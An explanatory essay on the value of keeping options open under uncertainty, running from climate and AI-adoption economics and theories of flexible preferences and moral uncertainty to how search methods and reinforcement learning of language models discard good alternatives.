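Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't determine whether the prospect of learning calls for larger or smaller emissions cuts now. They then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model. For most parameter values, the best policy cut emissions less today when better information was expected than when it wasn't. This goes against the common argument that the prospect of learning calls for stronger action now. Heavy cuts may still be justified in both cases, because the result only compares the best policy with learning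 to the best policy without it.

The result also depends on what "irreversible" means in the model. Climate economists have often modelled irreversibility as a rule that nobody can emit less than zero. This rule gives a reason to act early only if people might later want to go below zero and find they can't. In 2000 Gollier and colleagues thought that rather unlikely. Governments now count on removing carbon dioxide from the air in their long-term climate plans, so the assumption looks weaker than it did.

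### How fast should an economy adopt AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, a sector that has already switched may be unable to go back.

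Let Q be the quality of a technology and g its growth rate, with the subscripts O for old and N for new. The chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind is μ. If it is, the disaster arrives at a yearly rate of λ, and a sector that has switched is stuck with probability η. Damage in a stuck sector is δ times Q_N, and ρ is the discount rate. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

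Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains by using the new technology today. The right side is the chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by the lasting loss. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should switch, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial 20% chance of a disaster, with an expected wait of 20 years if it comes. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would be unable to go back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. By then, the chance that a disaster is still to come has fallen to about 3%.

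If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the model, faster growth favours slower adoption when the damage exceeds what the new technology produces. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology can do more lasting harm. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because more of the benefits lie far in the future. When the damage is less than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster.

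Some of the delay comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the two technologies are equally good at first, which means an early adopter takes a risk and gains nothing. With their figures, every sector stays on the old technology under the rule for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growing case and 9 in the faster one. If AI were already much better than the alternatives, there would be reason to adopt it sooner.

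The assumption about learning matters more. In their model, society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work. Gans (2024, final version 2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning that doesn't depend on adoption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harm shows up only through use.

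His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit of B per period, and with probability μ it also causes harm of D, which is larger than B. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. When adoption is reversible, full adoption now is worthwhile if

B − μD + β(1 − μ)B ≥ 0, that is, if μ ≤ (1 + β)B / (D + βB)

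where β is the discount factor. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the last denominator, which doesn't follow from its own objective.) With a benefit of 1, a harm of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, a planner who could never learn would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 50%. A planner who learns through use should adopt at anything up to about 66%, because a bad first period is a price worth paying for the information.

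Even if adoption is irreversible, the planner may want to adopt partially to learn. Using the same figures, the table shows what share of the economy should ideally adopt in the first period, assuming lab tests always detect the harm by the second.

| Chance of harm | How people discover it | If reversible | If irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | through use | 100% | 78% |
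| 40% | in the lab | 100% | 0% |
| 52% | never | 0% | 0% |
| 52% | through use | 100% | 46% |
| 52% | in the lab | 0% | 0% |

At a 40% chance of harm, irreversibility makes both kinds of learner more cautious than someone who will never learn. At a 52% chance, someone who would otherwise avoid the technology should try it in nearly half the economy, but only if using it is how they would learn whether it is harmful.

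Those large shares follow from another assumption, that learning grows in proportion to adoption. Fisher and Hanemann's reply to Freeman applies here too. Suppose a trial in 1% of the economy would be certain to reveal any harm. If the chance of harm is 40% and adoption is irreversible, the trial is worth about 0.54, compared with 0.40 for adopting in 78% of the economy. Gans argues for similar small-scale experiments in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), to identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

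Gans points out that lab tests can detect the direct effects of a technology but may miss what happens once people adapt to it. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Some of these harms may also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, where it may be impossible to withdraw language models even after it is clear that they harm learning. If both arguments hold for schools, the best policy is probably to introduce the models in some schools first and keep others without them for comparison.

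Regulators can also wait and respond after harm appears. In a later paper, *Regulating the direction of innovation* (2025), Gans finds that tools such as legal liability often work better than advance restrictions. Liability can make companies more careful beforehand, but a payment can't restore something irreplaceable, so the case for it is weakest where the harm is hardest to undo. Companies also have less reason than society to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage, and that keeping the most dangerous sectors from using it until the risk has fallen can help.

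### Why give up an option on purpose?

A planner acting alone is never worse off for having another option, as long as it chooses well. But an extra option can leave the planner worse off when other people react to what it is able to do. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the sale of a house as one example.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $16,000 to anyone else. Any price in between would suit both sides, but the seller might hold out for $19,000 because she knows the buyer would still gain by paying it. Now suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $19,000 would then cost him $24,000, so the seller knows he would refuse, and her best choice is to accept $16,000. The buyer saves $3,000 by making one of his own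 options worse.

The bet works only if the buyer can't get out of it and the seller knows that. If the buyer's friend would cancel the bet on request, the seller can hold out for $19,000 as before. A company that threatens a price war against any new competitor has the same problem. If a price war would hurt the company more than sharing the market, a competitor has little reason to believe the threat unless the company has made it costly to back down.

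Commitments like this are risky because, as with any irreversible step, the person who makes one can't respond to what he learns later. The buyer may find out only after committing that the seller has made a similar bet never to sell below $19,000. The two then can't agree on a price, even though both would gain from a sale.

People also bind themselves against their own later choices. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has the men tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs to be let go. The plan would fail if he could untie himself. He will know more once he has heard the song, but he expects to use that knowledge badly. He stays bound only as long as he needs to, and the crew untie him once the ship has passed.

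The value of waiting depends on somebody making a good decision later. In the valley example, with a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35 because the region will build the dam only if the survey is favourable. If a future government, short of money, would build it whatever the survey showed, waiting is worth only 0.90, and the region does better by flooding the valley now. A law that forbids the dam unless the survey is favourable restores the value of waiting to 1.35, provided that the future government can't repeal it.

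## What if the goal is uncertain or something has not been foreseen?

The valley planner was mostly unsure about facts, such as where a fish lives. The same arithmetic works when a system is unsure about its goal. Suppose a system has to choose between two plans and doesn't know which of two views about what matters is right. Plan A is worth 10 if the first view is right and 0 if the second is, and Plan B is the reverse. The system gives the first view a probability of 0.6.

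If the system chooses now, it picks plan A and expects 6. If it can find out which view is right before choosing, it gets 10 minus whatever it loses by waiting, so waiting is worthwhile as long as that loss is less than 4. A system that is 95% sure of the first view expects 9.5 from plan A, so it will wait only if the loss is less than 0.5. A system that is certain expects 10 and won't wait if it would lose anything by waiting.

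Suppose the evidence supports only 60% confidence, but the system is certain anyway, and waiting would reduce the payoff by 1. It picks plan A and gets 6 on average, when it could have had 9 by waiting. Like the planner who was too sure about the fish, the system plans faultlessly but loses the benefit of the open option because of its false certainty. This is one reason some researchers want AI systems to stay uncertain about their goals.

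### Choosing a menu before knowing one's tastes

The system in the illustration could name both views and put a probability on each. People often can't do this, but their choices may still show that they are unsure. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied someone who chooses a menu now and picks one item from it later.

Suppose a woman is booking a restaurant for a night several months away, when she is equally likely to be hungry or not. If she is hungry, steak will be worth 2 to her and salad 1. If she isn't, steak will be worth 0 and salad 2. A restaurant that serves only steak is worth 1 on average, one that serves only salad is worth 1.5, and one that serves both is worth 2. The combined menu is worth more than either shorter one only because she doesn't yet know whether she will be hungry. If she knew, the best dish on the combined menu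 would also be on one of the shorter menus.

A preference for flexibility means ranking a menu at least as high as any part of it. Kreps's theorem adds a condition about useless items: if adding soup to a menu doesn't improve it, then adding soup to a longer version of that menu doesn't improve it either. When there are finitely many options, anyone whose consistent ranking of menus meets these conditions behaves as if she valued each menu x by the formula

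V(x) = sum over s of [max over b in x of U(b, s)]

Here s is a taste she might have later, b is an item on the menu, and U(b, s) is what that item would be worth to her if she had that taste. As in the closed-loop formula, the "max" is on the inside, so she expects to choose after learning her taste. Kreps derives the list of tastes from her choices and doesn't assume that she has it in mind.

More than one list of moods can fit the same choices. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who always prefers the longer menu. Suppose the dishes are fish, pasta and steak. She might expect one of three moods, each with a different favourite worth 1 and the other two dishes worth 0. Or she might expect one of three moods that rank the dishes, with values of 2, 1 and 0: fish, steak, pasta in the first; pasta, fish,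 steak in the second; and steak, pasta, fish in the third. The table adds up the value of the best available dish in each mood.

| Menu | Only the favourite has value | All three dishes ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dish | 1 | 3 |
| Any two dishes | 2 | 5 |
| All three dishes | 3 | 6 |
| Fish, or a coin toss between pasta and steak | 2 | 4.5 |
| The same, plus a coin toss between fish and pasta | 2 | 5 |

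Longer menus of ordinary dishes are better under both lists of moods, so her choices between those menus can't show which list is right. The last two rows can, because the extra coin toss adds nothing if only favourites have value but is worth having if she ranks all three dishes.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, turned this into a general result. They let menus contain lotteries and assume the person will judge lotteries by expected utility once she knows her taste. Her choices between menus then fix the list of possible tastes almost completely. Apart from technical conditions, this only requires that she doesn't care whether she may also randomise among the items on a menu. Someone who is more uncertain, in the sense that more additions to a menu matter to her, must have a longer list. A corrigendum by Dekel, Lipman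 and colleagues (2007) strengthened the axioms for two narrower versions of the theorem, but not for the basic version.

Their model also allows a longer menu to be worse than a shorter one. Suppose a dieter values an apple at 3 and cake or crisps at 1. She may also crave sweet food, which the cake would satisfy by 2, or salty food, which the crisps would satisfy by 2. When she chooses a menu, she subtracts these amounts from its value. The apple alone is worth 3. Adding either the cake or the crisps lowers the menu's value to 1, and adding both lowers it to −1, so she would rather be offered only the apple.

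The same person can have some tastes that make her want flexibility and others that make her want commitment. Rationality therefore doesn't require a preference for keeping options open. Whether she wants to keep them open depends on whether she now agrees with the tastes she expects to act on later.

### Can a model include what nobody has thought of?

An unforeseen contingency is a possibility that a decision-maker doesn't think about when choosing. This differs from thinking of it and giving it a probability of zero. Dekel and his colleagues explain in their 1998 survey that mentioning an unforeseen event can change a decision, even if the speaker says only that it might or might not happen.

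One of their examples is a man who can buy an umbrella, save his money or invest it in Haiti. The umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't. Saving is worth 0 or 8. Investing is worth 10 if Haiti stays calm and −100 if there is a revolution. If he thinks only about the weather, investing looks best whether or not it rains. But if there is a 50% chance of rain, the umbrella is the better choice once the chance of revolution is above about 4%. A friend could save him a lot of money just by mentioning that a revolution is possible.

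Standard models of knowledge have trouble representing this man before his friend speaks. They list the possible states of the world and specify which ones a person can rule out. Dekel and colleagues report a proof that, under a few plausible assumptions, a person in such a model is either aware of everything or knows nothing. One of these assumptions is that nobody knows which specific event she is unaware of. The difficulty is that the same states have to describe both the world and the person's picture of it, which should be less complete.

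In *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, Kreps (1992) avoided the problem by reinterpreting his own menu model. A person who can't list what might happen can still suspect that she will want something different later. To test for this, Kreps wrote, "we ask the individual how much flexibility he wishes to preserve". The tastes in the formula stand for all the ways her ranking could change, whatever the cause.

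For some decisions this is good enough. Someone choosing a route to work doesn't need to list everything that might delay her, such as roadworks or an ambulance, if she has a good idea of how long each route takes. But the model recovers only the surprises that she gives some weight to, because the others don't affect how she ranks menus. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether the person in their model really fails to foresee anything. They also assume that she knows every action that will be available, which they call the most interesting assumption to relax. In the valley, a planner can allow for people changing their minds about wild rivers, but the menu can't include a technology that nobody has invented.

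*Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* (Gorno and Natenzon, 2018) proves that any preference for larger menus is consistent with extreme pessimism about one's own future tastes. Wanting a longer menu therefore isn't clear evidence that a person expects surprises, and other data are needed to tell which description is right.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compare the options people value having with what they later choose. Suppose a diner sees no advantage in a restaurant that serves salad as well as steak, but once there she sometimes orders the salad, and not just to break a tie. She has overlooked one of her own tastes. If she insists on having salad available but never orders it, she may just like having a choice. The test needs repeated observations, but after a surprise the diner will probably book differently. It also detects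 only tastes she missed completely, not a vague feeling that something is missing.

*Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont, 2017) studies the vague feeling that there is something one has not foreseen. In its example, Hal will need a new phone in six months, and his mother will buy it for him. If Hal is unsure only about prices and features, he can leave her instructions for every combination. If he suspects that the best phone will be one he has never heard of, no instructions he can write will cover it. Piermont proves that a fully aware person is always willing to commit to some contingent plan, which specifies a choice for each foreseen case. Someone who would rather pay to delay than accept any such plan must know that she is unaware of something. *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov, 2018) also uses choices over time, to distinguish unforeseen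 events from foreseen events whose likelihood is unclear.

Piermont's result shows a limit of closed-loop policies. Such a policy is a contingent plan, and it protects the valley's future only against surprises that its clauses cover. Suppose the region adopts the earlier rule of flooding the valley once demand is high enough, unless the fish lives only there. Eight years later, someone invents a cheap way to store wind power. Under the rule, the region would still flood the valley. To use the invention instead, the region needs both a good rule and the power to change it.

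That power is much harder to value. Piermont treats the strength of a person's reluctance to commit as purely subjective, so two planners with the same evidence could reasonably give up very different amounts to keep a plan open. Surprises can also hurt a planner who waits. The region might leave the valley dry and then face an electricity shortage that nobody had predicted. Something unforeseen may happen after any decision, but this favours waiting only where a surprise would be easier to deal with from the more flexible position.

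### What is it worth to find out what matters?

Doubt about values is easier to quantify when a decision-maker can name the competing views. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, apply the standard value-of-information calculation to ethics. They call something moral information if it should change a person's confidence in some fundamental moral claim, whether it is an argument, an intuition or an experience. Like a survey of the river, it has value for a decision only if it could change the choice.

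Their main example is a foundation with $10 million to give away. It can pay for malaria prevention, which buys one year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. Or it can fund campaigns to free hens from cages, where every $100 would improve a year of life for 3,800 hens. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that better conditions for hens have no moral value. She gives a 1% chance to the view that improving one hen's year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If that view is right, the hen campaigns are worth 3.8 million human years. Multiplied by the 1% chance, that comes to 38,000, which is less than the 100,000 from malaria prevention, so on her present views she should fund malaria prevention.

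If she could learn for certain which view is right, there would be a 99% chance that nothing would change and a 1% chance that she would switch and gain the equivalent of 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years on average, or $3.7 million at the price of malaria prevention.

This looks very different from the system that was 95% sure and would give up only 0.5 out of 10, because in that illustration 10 was at stake under both views. If plan B were worth 100 under the less likely view, the system that is 95% sure should give up as much as 5 to find out which view is right. A small doubt can justify a long wait if acting on the wrong view would be bad enough.

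Such results depend on how the decision-maker compares stakes across moral views. The foundation's leader assumes that a year of human life is equally valuable under both views, but MacAskill and colleagues show elsewhere in the book that other assumptions are possible. Someone who comes to think that animals count as much as humans could believe either that animals matter far more than she had thought or that humans matter far less. If everything mattered only a hundredth as much under the view that favours hens, learning the truth would be worth about $37,000 instead of $3.7 million. MacAskill and colleagues think both comparisons are permissible, so a planner can't work out the value of waiting from its confidence in each view alone.

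The value of studying ethics also depends on how reliable the answer is. Research cannot provide certainty about ethics, so MacAskill and his co-authors suppose that the leader studies the philosophical literature to see which side most of the arguments favour. If the literature is right 90% of the time, studying it is worth about $2.3 million. If it is right 75% of the time, studying it is worth about $300,000. It is worth nothing once reliability falls to about 73%, because she would then fund malaria prevention whatever she read.

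Reflection also takes time away from acting. In another of their examples, Sophie, a student, can either work for a charity abroad or earn more as a lawyer and help her family. With the figures they invent for her, knowing exactly how much more her family should count would be worth up to sixteen years of a forty-year career. They don't recommend sixteen years of study, since she might learn most of what she needs in a few. They also note that people can lose career options by studying for too long.

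### Will later views be better, or only different?

These calculations assume that later moral views will tend to be closer to the truth. Plans A and B show how much this matters. Suppose reflection gives a verdict that is right with the same probability whichever view is correct. If that probability is 90%, a system that follows the verdict gets 9 on average, compared with 6 for choosing now. At 75% it gets 7.5, and at 60% it gets 6, so it gains nothing by reflecting. At 50% it gets 5, so it would have done better to choose at the start.

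The foundation's leader is safe from that last result because she can read a weak argument and ignore it. But a person or institution whose values have changed will usually think the new values are right and act on them, whether the change came from good arguments or propaganda.

The menu model alone doesn't reveal this problem. If a diner wants salad when the night comes, then salad is the right choice for her, and nobody asks whether her new taste is correct. Moral views, unless they are also just tastes, can be mistaken. If people in the region came to despise wildlife, they might flood the valley without guilt, and the planner who had kept it open for the wildlife's sake would have little reason to be pleased.

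MacAskill and colleagues partly settle the matter by definition, since they count a change of mind as a response to moral information only if the person *should* have changed her mind. That leaves open how many actual changes will meet this condition. They suggest that people estimate this from how often past study changed their views and how much difference it made. They credit the philosopher Christian Tarsney with the objection that frequent changes may instead show that people are overconfident and too easily impressed by each new argument. They accept that this happens, but reply that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also keep people from changing their views when they should.

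They offer other evidence. People who study ethics encounter more arguments than people who don't. Philosophers are more likely than the general public to think that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and probably also more likely to think that people in rich countries owe a lot to strangers. Past societies defended slavery and the subjection of women, and moral philosophers such as Mill helped change people's minds.

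The point about arguments is the strongest, because a careful reasoner can expect to do at least as well with more evidence. It applies less well to a whole society over fifty years, when much of what changes people's minds isn't evidence. The philosophers' opinions show that people who study ethics tend to hold certain views, but they may have leaned that way before they chose to study it. Thinkers can also be influential without improving the world. MacAskill and his co-authors include Marx in their list of influential thinkers, and few people would describe his effect on the world as simply good or simply bad.

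History is difficult to use as evidence of moral progress because people judge the past by today's values, so almost any path that led to those values would look like progress. A society whose values had worsened could also believe it had improved. The abolition of slavery is still better evidence than this objection suggests, because many of the arguments for it appealed to things slavery's defenders already accepted. These arguments exposed false beliefs about the enslaved people or showed that the defenders were making an exception they couldn't justify. A planner has most reason to wait for changes of this kind, since it could agree in advance that they would be improvements.

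If waiting lowers the payoff by 1, the system that is 60% sure of the first view needs later verdicts to be right more than 70% of the time, which is a fairly modest standard. A system that is 95% sure, with good reason, would need verdicts that are right more than 95% of the time even if waiting didn't lower the payoff at all.

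## How does a fast search discard good alternatives?

A maximiser returns the plan with the highest score, however small its lead over the second. Suppose the valley planner scores the dam at 100 and the upstream weir at 99, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. If no other evidence favours either option, there is about a 44% chance that the weir is really better. The planner still recommends the dam, without showing how close the scores were.

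Discarding a good alternative does little harm if someone can correct the scores and run the search again. It does more harm when the system is still learning, because the system usually learns nothing further about an alternative it has dropped.

### Giving up after one bad result

Suppose a system can choose repeatedly between two options. Option A always pays 0.45. Option B pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. B is equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of success on each try, or bad, with a 20% chance. The system can find out which only by trying B.

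At first B is worth 0.5 on average, so the system tries it. After a single failure, the chance that B is good falls to 20% and its expected payoff falls to 0.32. If the system always chooses the option that currently looks better, it then switches to A. A success and a failure cancel out, so in general it abandons B once failures exceed successes by one. It learns nothing about B from choosing A, so it never goes back.

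If B is good, let q be the chance that this ever happens. Either the first trial fails, or it succeeds and failures later have to make up two steps instead of one. This gives

q = 0.2 + 0.8q²

The solution that applies here is q = 1/4, so the system discards a good option a quarter of the time. If it waits until failures are two ahead, the chance falls to 1/16, and at three ahead it falls to 1/64.

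If B is bad, waiting for it to fall one more step behind takes about 1.7 trials on average, and each of those trials yields 0.25 less than A would have. But if B is good, keeping it yields an extra 0.35 on every later trial. With these figures, a system that has just seen B fail on the first trial should try it again if it has at least six choices left, and otherwise switch to A.

Even the best possible learner can settle on the worse option. The economist Michael Rothschild proved this in 1974 for a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* compares the seller's problem to a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. The seller learns about a price mainly by charging it, and each experiment may lose some sales. At some point another experiment is no longer worth the expected loss, so the seller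 stops experimenting and may keep the wrong price for good.

This also happens in the illustration. If the system discounts each later payoff by a factor of 0.9, it does best to drop B once failures are two ahead of successes, and so it discards a good B one time in sixteen. With a factor of 0.98, it does best to wait until failures are three ahead. A more patient learner discards a good option less often, but any learner that discounts the future will sometimes do so. A system that has settled on an inferior plan may therefore have searched well and been unlucky.

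### When one candidate takes over

Evolutionary algorithms search with a population of candidates. In each generation they keep the better ones and copy them with small random changes. Selection can remove alternatives very quickly, even though the search starts from many places at once.

Goldberg and Deb, who compared four common selection methods, measured this speed by the takeover time. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds of selection until the population consists entirely of copies of the best candidate, starting from a single one. If each generation has λ candidates and only the best μ of them leave copies, the takeover time is

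τ = ln λ / ln(λ/μ)

according to *Evolutionary Computing*, a set of course slides that credits the formula to Goldberg and Deb.

Suppose there are 100 candidates. If the best 50 survive, each leaves two copies, so the best candidate goes from 1 copy to 2, 4, 8 and so on, and fills the population in about 6.6 generations. If only the best 10 survive, each leaves ten copies, and the best candidate fills the population in 2 generations. The slides also give a formula for a much slower method, in which a candidate's chance of being copied is proportional to its score. With 100 candidates, the best one then takes about 460 generations to fill the population.

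Takeover time leaves out the random changes that create new candidates and keep some variety in a real population. But after a takeover, all the new candidates are variations on one ancestor, which was only the best found so far. Researchers call this premature convergence if the population settles before finding the best region to search.

Suppose the first population of designs for the valley has 99 dams and one weir. The weir is a sound idea, but the first drawing of it is poor and scores below most of the dams. With the harsher selection, it disappears in the first generation, before the search can improve the drawing. Weaker selection gives it longer but doesn't protect it indefinitely. When two kinds of design score equally well, chance differences in how often each is copied add up until one dies out.

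Quality-diversity methods avoid discarding good alternatives by limiting which candidates compete with each other. In MAP-Elites, a widely used method of this kind, the designer picks a few features in which solutions can differ and uses them to divide the possible solutions into cells. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell. If the features are the height of a structure and the area it floods, a weir never competes with a large dam. The search ends with an archive of the best design it found in each cell, which is useful if conditions change. For example, a walking robot with an archive of different gaits may already have one that works after a leg breaks.

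The archive uses a lot of computing time, mostly on kinds of design that will never contain the overall winner. With ten divisions per feature, two features make 100 cells, but six make a million. The designer also has to choose the features beforehand, and the method preserves variety only in those features. For example, an archive sorted by height and flooded area could be full of concrete structures and contain no plan for using less electricity.

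### Does training narrow what a language model can solve?

Researchers have found a similar narrowing in language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are correct, and pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

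First-attempt success and success over many attempts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average first-attempt success is 15.5%, and with 256 attempts it would almost certainly solve the first problem and have a 92% chance of solving the second. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average first-attempt success nearly triples to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

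Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | First attempt, training problems | Within 256 attempts, training problems | First attempt, new problems | Within 256 attempts, new problems |
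|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, the first 150 steps raised first-attempt success by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised first-attempt success by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

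Of 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 over many attempts. A trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain why the original model solved more. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 easier problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

The loss did not occur with every training algorithm. Three of the six compared left pass@256 on new problems level with the original model's or slightly above it.

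### Why do successful answers crowd out other good answers?

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of whatever worked. The model then tries fewer other things and finds fewer new successes, so the next round reinforces an even narrower set. Similarly, the system in the two-option illustration stopped learning about B because it no longer tried B.

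Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. It is zero when the model is certain of the next word. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless someone intervened. They fitted the relation

R = −a·eᴴ + b

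where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for the model and task. Performance rises as entropy falls, and it reaches its ceiling of b − a when there is no entropy left to lose.

Rewarding an answer can lower or raise entropy. If there are two possible words, raising the likelier one from 80% to 90% cuts entropy from 0.50 to 0.33, while raising the rarer one from 10% to 20% increases it from 0.33 to 0.50. But the model mostly samples words that already have a high probability, so most rewards go to those words and entropy tends to fall. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also traces this fall mainly to the words that training reinforces.

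Cui and colleagues therefore restricted the updates that reduce entropy most. Their summary in the documentation for the training program verl, *Recipe* (2025), reports that one version of this method raised average scores on seven mathematics tests from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Keeping entropy high is not a reliable goal in itself. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method that drove entropy close to zero early on still scored 71% on a mathematics test, against 77.2% for the best method. With the other fix that Cui and colleagues proposed, accuracy in a long run fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output more random until its entropy matched the original model's. It then solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the original, so extra randomness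 at the end evidently restores only part of the lost variety.

### Are the lost solutions gone?

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point at which a trained model loses alternatives. They used a number puzzle for which a program can list every solution. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7.

Between steps 50 and 275 of training, a 3-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rose from 5% to 29%. Over the same period, the share of all valid solutions that it produced in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. (Earlier, this share had risen from 10%, largely because the untrained model rarely wrote its answers in a valid form.)

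Zhou and Li then gave the trained model the first number and operation of solutions it rarely started. Its success rate with these solutions rose from 2% to 21%. The model had succeeded only 11% of the time when given the same openings at step 50. Training had made it better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to begin them. In a second run with another algorithm, the openings helped less, raising success from 10% to 19%.

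These alternatives were lost during the search, so some could be recovered. Because Zhou and Li had saved a copy of the model at step 50, they could blend it with part of the late model. The mixture found 37% more of the solutions with no loss of first-attempt success. Asking the model to use a different method did not recover the missing solutions.

### Does longer training make the narrowing worse?

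In the run by Yue and colleagues, the model could solve fewer problems the longer it trained. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same on two sets of harder mathematics problems. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, average first-attempt success rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

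One explanation for the loss of alternatives is the choice of problems the model trains on. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one is correct, its success rate is probably high enough that it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on the method it already uses most and make it less likely to solve other problems.

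The same experiments weaken the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but the total number of solvable problems fell because the model lost the ability to solve even more. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct attempt, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests.

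They then designed a method that concentrates on such problems. On one olympiad-level test, it kept pass@256 at the original 78.5%, while a standard method let it fall to 68.7%. On 30 competition problems, the number solved within 256 attempts rose from 16 to 19. However, the method's first-attempt success rate on the olympiad-level test was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for the best of the other methods.

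Other work found gains from training for longer. *Ring-Zero* (2026) measured pass@1024 during the training of a trillion-parameter model. That score rose early and then levelled off, while first-attempt success kept climbing. The model's focus narrowed, but without the fall that Yue and colleagues saw.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how practising familiar steps can let a model solve problems it almost always failed before. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a thousand and has about an 18% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. If practice raises its accuracy to 90% per step, without teaching it any new kind of step, it succeeds in about 12% of attempts and is practically certain to solve the problem with 256 attempts.

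In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues still described the question as under debate and offered a way to reconcile the results. They trained a small network to recognise images, showing it some classes far more often than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. The range of images it could classify within several attempts shrank, but a network that started from random settings showed no such loss. Training on the rare classes widened the range at first, but after prolonged training the network began to forget the common ones.

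On this account, long training helps most where the original model is weak, because it has much to gain and little to forget. In familiar fields, losses on easier problems can outweigh gains on harder ones. The account fits earlier reports, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, that long training let models solve a wider range of problems in unfamiliar reasoning tasks.

The evidence now shows that reinforcement learning can make new problems solvable and can also remove solutions the model used to find. Which effect is larger depends on the choice of problems and on when training stops. Most of the detailed measurements come from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how large either effect is in the strongest models.

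### Do different models converge on the same answers?

Asking several models could recover lost alternatives. If three models each independently overlook the weir half the time, all three miss it only one time in eight. But if they always give the same answers, they all miss it half the time.

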